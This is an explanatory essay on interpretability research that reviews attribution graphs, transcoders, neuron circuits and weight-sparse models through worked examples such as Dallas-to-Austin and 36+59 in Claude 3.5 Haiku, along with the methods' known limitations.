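Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues built, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the Texas features, much like the one in the earlier trace of Gemma-2-2B.

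The results of the interventions mostly matched this structure. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

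In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's intermediate conclusion, Texas, with California. They traced the same question about Oakland and found a group of California features in the role that the Texas features had played. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The activated features represented California, so the model still had to get from the state to its capital, which it would not have had to do if it had been steered directly towards "Sacramento".

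The California features evidently outweighed the shortcut from "Dallas", which was still in the prompt. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate those features, so we can't infer from the result how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run. Features for places that aren't U.S. states needed stronger activation to work, which suggests that the step from a place to its capital partly depends on what kind of place it is.

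### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also answer "36+59=" without writing out any intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues found that it estimates the approximate size of the sum and works out the last digit on separate paths:

- On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

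The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate can be off by several units without making the answer wrong.

Between the inputs and the sums, both paths contain what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The model needs an intermediate step of this kind because a single unit can't detect a sum in general. If the two numbers make separate contributions to a unit's input h, then

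h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because each side contains the same four contributions. Suppose a unit fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Both terms on the left are then above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The unit would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. The argument applies to transcoder features and to ordinary ReLU neurons alike.

To see what each feature computes, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36. The last-digit path collapsed, the approximate path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. But suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact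 numbers.

#### Does the addition work elsewhere?

Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active in text that contains no plus sign, including tables of astronomical measurements and business costs, and a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In the citation, adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

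The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but other features detect that the expression continues, and the model then uses 9 as an input to the multiplication.

These findings make it possible to compare the two cases with the requirements for a reasoning mechanism:

| Requirement | Dallas to Austin | 36 + 59 |
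|---|---|---|
| Derives an intermediate conclusion | Yes. Inhibiting Dallas weakens Texas. | Yes. Inhibiting the final 6 weakens "the sum ends in 5". |
| Uses it to reach the answer | Yes. Swapping Texas for California gives "Sacramento". | Yes. Swapping "6 plus 9" for "9 plus 9" changes 1995 to 1998. |
| Works on new content | Partly. Features from the Oakland prompt work in the Dallas prompt. | Largely. The same features add numbers in citations and tables. |

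Both are good examples of reasoning mechanisms, though there is better evidence that the addition mechanism generalizes. Researchers could still test the capitals mechanism with an invented town in Texas.

Neither case fully explains how the model computes each step. Swapping the lookup features shows that their directions affect the last digit, but not that the model stores a table, since it may add numbers along a helix instead. The model's own account doesn't explain this either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph for its answer showed the same two paths as before.

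### Circuits without a dictionary

Researchers don't need an SAE or a transcoder to find a circuit like this. Arora and colleagues traced the circuit for the agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own MLP neurons. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

This seems to contradict Marks and colleagues, who needed about 1,500 neurons to explain only half of Pythia-70M's performance. But they used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the blocks' outputs, which have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden layer, which does have a privileged basis. In Llama, using the hidden layer instead of the MLP's outputs alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

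They closed the remaining gap with SAEs by estimating effects with a better method. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they treated attention patterns and normalisation as constants, but they also replaced each neuron's nonlinear function with a straight line through its value on the given prompt. A single backward pass then gave all the effects. They tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

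Arora and colleagues tested the connections separately. They started with the 1,000 neurons that had the largest effects and ranked the possible edges between them. When they kept the strongest tenth of the edges and ablated everything else, faithfulness was still above 80 per cent. This is a harder test than ablating nodes alone.

Arora and colleagues also found the steps from city to state to capital in neurons. For the question about Dallas, they traced 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals.

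One neuron, which fires on "is" in phrases about state capitals, was important for many of the 50 questions the researchers tried. By changing its activation, they could make the model answer most questions with the state instead of the capital, for instance "Texas" instead of "Austin". This fits the two-step account well, because if the model has already computed the state, disrupting the next step could leave the state as its answer.

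Researchers found similar steps in a different model, with different units, so the steps are less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder. The neurons are also part of the model itself, so they certainly exist, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. But they aren't always easy to interpret. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The researchers also picked the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 may complicate the explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

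### Checking a known mechanism

In a few cases, researchers already know something about the mechanism and can compare it with an attribution graph. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to recover this behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features.

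The graph led to many relevant features. Several fire just before large numbers in a sequence, including years, prices and percentages. But their effects on the output were less tidy than those of the neurons. Goodfire calculated how much each feature directly promotes every possible end year for every possible starting year:

| Feature | Active for which starting years | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
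| 425104 | Nearly all | Years after 12, especially after 60, almost regardless of the starting year |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Years from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Years around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Small numbers, including years that are too early |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

Feature 425104 was the strongest input to the answer "18", but it would also promote 62 after a starting year of 90. The feature for even years fires most strongly between contrasting words, as in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests it represents opposition in general.

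The narrow features could be pieces of a general rule that the transcoder has split up, or distractions that the researchers found because they selected features using only the 1711 prompt. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The calculation also treats each feature in isolation and leaves out its effects through later features, so a feature that seems unrelated to the starting year may still help compare the years.

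The replication therefore supports using attribution graphs to find relevant parts quickly. It doesn't show that the transcoder recovered the mechanism Hanna and colleagues described. Goodfire analyzed only the graph and the logit calculations, so a natural next step would be to intervene on these features.

### Graphs based on correlation

Connecting two features that tend to occur together takes much less computation than measuring how one affects the other. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds its "feature flow circuits" this way. It takes SAEs from several layers, for instance layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B, and connects two features in neighbouring SAEs if both are active above a fixed level on the same input and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. It then keeps the edges that occur more often on prompts with a target behaviour,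 such as toxic text, than on other prompts.

A similarity of 0.1 allows an angle of 84 degrees, although even that much agreement is uncommon between random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The larger problem is that the method favours information that persists over information that the model transforms, and a circuit is supposed to explain the transformations. If the model writes Texas into the stream before layer 6 and leaves it there, the SAEs at layers 6 and 12 may both have a Texas feature. These two features pass both tests even if the model computed nothing new between the layers. The step from Dallas to Texas could fail, because the directions for a city and its state needn't be similar.

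An edge between two Texas features can still be causal, since removing the feature at layer 6 might remove the one at layer 12. But co-activation and similarity don't establish this. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria only approximate causal influence. They rely instead on changing parts of the method, such as by dropping the similarity test or replacing the SAE with a random projection, and measuring how well steering works.

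The similarity test mattered for one behaviour, because without it, steering Gemma away from agreeing with the user produced unusable text. On toxic prompts, dropping the test made steering slightly more effective. These experiments show whether the selected directions are good for steering, but none of them tests whether changing a feature at one layer affects the feature at the other end of the edge. The method may be useful for choosing steering vectors, but calling the graph a circuit requires evidence for its edges.

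#### A causal graph within one layer

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, make a stronger claim. They trained SAEs with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using prompts from three reasoning benchmarks. For each prompt they averaged the activations over all tokens, so each feature had a single value. They then took the 64 most frequently active features and searched for a sparse set of weights W that predicts each feature from the others:

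C ≈ CW

Each row of C contains the feature values for one prompt. A penalty discourages loops so that the edges have a direction. The paper interprets these edges as causal dependencies between concepts.

The weights in W describe statistical dependence, which is often consistent with several causal structures. In the Texas example, T is 1 whenever the prompt names Dallas or Houston, so T = D + H, which can be rearranged as D = T − H. The first formula would produce arrows from Dallas and Houston to Texas, and the second would produce arrows from Texas and Houston to Dallas. Both graphs fit the data perfectly, neither has a loop, and their weights have the same total size.

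Another objection is that all 64 features come from the same layer, while information in a transformer travels from earlier layers to later ones. One feature at layer 12 can't cause another at layer 12, at any token. If two of them are related, the reason lies in earlier layers or in the prompts. An edge between them may show which concepts are related, but it can't be a step in the model's computation.

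Meherab and colleagues report a "Causal Fidelity Score" of 5.65 for their graph, compared with 1.03 for randomly chosen features. To calculate it, they set a feature to zero in C, multiply by W again and measure how much the predicted values of its neighbours change. They therefore intervene only in the fitted equation and never change an activation in GPT-2 to measure its effect on the rest of the model.

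The design of the comparison also favours the graph. The method selects features with many outgoing edges in W, then uses W to measure their effects. Randomly chosen features often have no outgoing edges, so their measured effect is zero and many of the ratios reach the cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues conclude that the score would be higher without the cap, but a high score shows only that features with outgoing edges affect other features in the equation. The researchers do advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence, which is a better description than "causal".

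#### When co-activation helps

Statistics of this kind can still be useful alongside the weights. Ameisen and colleagues wanted to describe connections that hold across many prompts. They calculated a weight V between each pair of features from the source's decoders and the target's encoder. Many large weights turned out to be meaningless, because the two features were never active together and the connection therefore never affected anything. The researchers filtered these out by multiplying each weight by a measure of co-activation:

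V × (average of a_s · a_t) / (average of a_t)

More of the strongest remaining connections made sense. Co-activation alone can't create a connection, because the result is zero whenever V is zero. But it can exaggerate one, and Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small weights became strong connections after the adjustment.

Researchers could test the edges in the two graphs from 2026 in a similar way. For CircuitSteer, they could reduce the earlier feature within its normal range, run the intervening layers and measure the change in the later feature. They could then compare connected pairs with unconnected pairs that are active together equally often. For the concept graphs, they would first have to take the features from different layers. If the later feature changed more in connected pairs, and in the predicted direction, the edges would be evidence of causal influence. To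 justify calling either graph a circuit, researchers would also have to show how much of a stated behaviour remains when the model can use only those connections.

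## What feature circuits still leave unexplained

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as constants, fills gaps in the transcoder's output with error nodes, and describes a replacement model instead of the original. These simplifications make the graphs readable, but each leaves out part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give examples of what the graphs miss, including prompts for which they call their own graphs "essentially useless".

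### Why a head attends where it does

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features on the first "Sally" feed directly into the output. The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why a head attended to it. The reason presumably involves the preceding word "Aunt", since this is a typical task for induction heads. Earlier methods could show that connection in small attention-only models.

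The graph for a multiple-choice question leaves out even more. Given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865 for the year the Second World War ended, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to features on or just after the letter B in the question. It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features mattered. The usual interventions for testing a graph hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't expose this kind of gap.

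Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the missing step, again in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and the head computes both from the residual stream. If SAE features describe the stream at both positions, one can multiply out the product:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of aᵢ · aⱼ · (dᵢ · W dⱼ), plus terms for biases and errors

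Here i is a feature at the position that attends, j is a feature at the position it attends to, a is an activation and d a decoder direction. The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, this pair adds 3 to the score.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt by attending from the name to the title before it. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only in the keys of the copying heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This supports the usual account of induction, except that the heads match partly on meaning and not just on the preceding token.

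In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to positions where the "correct answer" features are active. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. Error nodes obscured the features' inputs from other tokens, so it remained unclear how the model computes the features.

Attention also largely determined the answer when the model had to say whether the color of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model derives "yellow" from "banana" and compares it with the color in the question. The answer depended on which heads carried the features on "banana", and the features themselves did not clearly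 show why one question led to "Yes" and the other to "No". Someone who looked only at the features could easily have assumed that the model first derives the banana's color, which it doesn't seem to do.

The method explains attention scores, but how much attention a position gets also depends on the scores at other positions. A position with a score of 4 gets 88 per cent of a head's attention if the only other position has a score of 2, and 50 per cent if the other position also has a score of 4. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions that lower another position's score, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. They also had to replace transcoders, which were meant to explain the MLP blocks, with an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, because otherwise an edge could pass through too many combinations of heads to trace. This makes the steps through MLP blocks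 no longer linear, so the graphs explain attention better but the MLP blocks somewhat less well.

Another approach is to simplify the attention itself, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did in GPT-2. Across ten graphs, the simplified model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary model to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into interpretable components and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained.

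### Error nodes

An error node has edges leading out of it but none leading in, so researchers can't trace a computation back past it. Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens.

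Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from a feature and 20 per cent from an error node, and the feature gets 80 per cent of its input from the prompt and 20 per cent from another error node. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because errors enter at both steps.

Ameisen and colleagues list similar values, 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for the replacement score, for a representative graph from an 18-layer research model. They used the largest cross-layer transcoder they trained for that model, with 10 million features. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of this difference. In another example, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

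Without error nodes to correct it, the replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, the researchers had selected prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in their most interesting case studies, had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model.

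Error nodes can also dominate a graph. In one example, a user asks for a password-stealing macro, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refuses, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising because the transcoder saw little text like this in training. In their overview of later work by several organisations, Lindsey and colleagues still report that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

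Newer transcoders have improved the scores somewhat. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts. Its transcoder allows 360 active features per token and distributes them across layers as needed. With the same number of features but a fixed allocation for each layer, the scores were 0.894 and 0.577. Tracing the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did in an 8-billion-parameter model, avoids error nodes.

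Neither score counts mistakes in the labels. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled features even for addition, where they could later check every pair of inputs. Based on the text that activated it, they labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was actually for "6 plus 9". They expect such mistakes to be more common in areas less clear-cut than arithmetic.

### The right activations by the wrong route

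A transcoder could reproduce a model's activations perfectly but compute them in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the transcoder's computation matches the model's. This differs from a circuit's faithfulness score, which measures how much of a behaviour the circuit preserves.

To test it, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed in the original model. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence one another. But the comparison did not account for whether an effect was positive or negative, and some agreement may have been automatic, as with the other interventions on these graphs.

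They also made the same change to the activations of both models. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a relative squared error of about 0.4, which is the error expected for two changes of equal size with that similarity (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4). In a more detailed breakdown, the similarity after one layer was 60 to 80 per cent. The errors compound over further layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, while its size can become completely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a coarse level, but that predictions are much worse many layers ahead than a few layers ahead.

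#### A circuit with a missing step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which also appeared as a post on LessWrong, demonstrates the problem in a network whose mechanism the researchers built themselves. The network receives four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It does so in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 if a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. A second neuron does the same with a and b swapped, and two more compare c with d in this way. The sum of all four is the number of pairs that differ.
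2. A neuron in the second layer subtracts 1 from this sum and applies ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and directly produced the results for both layers. The transcoder's circuit therefore has no second step, although the real network fails without its second-layer neuron.

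The training objective favours such shortcuts. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on a feature depends on the combined length of all its decoder vectors. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature writes to both layers than when a second feature is added later. Using a separate transcoder for each layer prevents this shortcut, because each one writes only to its own layer.

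The evidence from real models is less direct because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows the true circuits, so they can't test faithfulness directly. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas with separate transcoders the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

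Because of this bias, the direct path from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be partly a product of the transcoder. The Texas features are harder to explain this way, since the bias tends to remove intermediate steps. The California experiment also supports them.

One commenter on the post cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two networks could both multiply any numbers correctly but have different circuits, because one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict a model's answers, but it does matter for the claim that a model reasons through an intermediate conclusion, because that claim is about how the model reaches its answer.

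### Features that stay inactive

Attribution graphs show only active features, but a model may give an answer because a feature was inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. If, for example, a question adds 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature and a familiar name subtracts 4, the feature's activation is zero. It therefore doesn't appear in the graph, even though its inactivity helps explain why the model answers at all.

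Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons work well if researchers already suspect what might be missing. Otherwise, they would have to search through tens of millions of inactive features. One proposal is to ablate active features one at a time and see which inactive features switch on.

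Looking at connections across many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. If one feature always turns another off, the two are never active together, so Ameisen and colleagues' co-activation filter removes the connection.

Feature splitting makes it harder to generalise from one graph to another. No feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", so the circuits for two of these prompts may share few nodes even if the model does the same thing on both. Smaller transcoders have more general features but capture less of the computation.

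### Graphs that don't read as explanations

David Udell replicated the method of Marks and colleagues in GPT-2 Small, hoping to read the resulting graphs as pseudocode, an informal description of an algorithm, but this didn't work. The feature with the most influence on the output seemed to match the model's prediction on only two of five prompts. After "Make America Great", GPT-2 gives "Again" a probability of 95 per cent, but the top feature promoted capitalised transition words in general. After a line from a song, the top feature promoted code.

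Even in the two better cases, the graph did not explain the prediction. In one, "Copyright (C", the top feature promoted a closing bracket, but its strongest inputs either had no clear meaning or promoted casual exclamations. Udell concludes that ordinary SAEs can't provide complete explanations and that cross-layer transcoders, which had produced a readable account of addition, probably can.

Five prompts are a small sample. The method may also have been at a disadvantage because Udell applied it to single prompts. Marks and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, which removes features that matter equally to both. Udell also considers one property the main strength of cross-layer transcoders, but that property lets them skip steps, so their graphs may be easier to read partly because they are simpler than the model.

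A small circuit can also leave out the feature that matters most on a given prompt. When Gemma 2B has to name the first letter of a word that starts with E, two features of an SAE on its residual stream have by far the largest estimated effects on the answer, on average. A small circuit would keep only these two. But on about 20 per cent of the prompts, a different feature has the largest effect, and its direction is usually almost at right angles to both. These effects are gradient estimates, so we can't tell how often the small circuit would give a wrong answer.

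### Training models with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the language model itself easier to interpret, so they didn't need a second network. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

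A circuit with only 12 nodes and 9 edges determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. At the opening mark, the first MLP block computes two numbers. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit explains both where the head attends and what it copies, and it has no error nodes because its nodes and edges are parts of the model.

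Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens therefore gives the same average, 0.1, as a flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Long nested lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

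These models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The bridges also bring back a version of the original problem, because the sparse model is again a separate network that may work differently from its target.

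*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights and finds that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, but far fewer in ordinary ones, including Pythia-70M.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

To find a circuit in a sparse model, Gao and colleagues search for the smallest set of nodes that can perform a task when all the others are held at their average values. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* shows that a similar search can produce circuits that contradict each other. The post uses sparse models trained on simple stories and a version of the indirect object task in which the model must choose between "him" and "her". In every sentence used for the search, the two people were of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun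 that fits the first name or by choosing the one that doesn't fit the second.

In 77 of 100 runs with different random seeds, the search found a circuit that performed well enough. But when both people had the same gender, many of these circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time on such sentences, so it can't have been using the same rule as those circuits. A single run could therefore have produced a small, readable circuit with a good score but the wrong explanation of the model's behaviour.

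The search even found a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten for the normal pronoun task. In another case, the full model attended strongly to the name, while the circuit attended evenly to all tokens and still got the right answer.

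These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse weights. Gao and colleagues replaced the other nodes with averages. The author set them to zero instead, which gave smaller circuits, but suspects that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also say their ablations are not a perfect test. The author expects attribution graphs to do better, because researchers don't prune them by directly optimising the model's performance on the task, but says someone should check this.

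A commenter who works on a related method suggested how the search goes wrong. Suppose four nodes contribute 4, 3, −5 and −2 to a logit. Their contributions cancel out, but a search that removes the two negative nodes leaves a total of 7. The commenter proposed removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do the most damage. If the circuit is right, the model should still perform the task whichever of those nodes are removed.

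### Decomposing the weights

The commenter's own method, parameter decomposition, splits a trained model's weights instead of its activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler ones,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and looks for parts of which only a few matter on any given input. A part might, for example, turn "Dallas" into Texas and have no effect on prompts about cooking. Each part would then describe an operation, whereas an SAE feature describes a value that some operation has produced. Since the parts add up to the model's own weights, there is also less room for a separate network to reach the same activations by another route.

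Gao and colleagues mention two 2025 versions of the method, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. In March of that year, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that this line of work had had initial success in small-scale settings. According to the commenter, researchers have since used it to trace computations in language models, but pruning the resulting graphs caused problems similar to those in the sparse models. The developers now train their decompositions with adversarially chosen ablations, because simpler ablations did not reliably show which parts the model uses.
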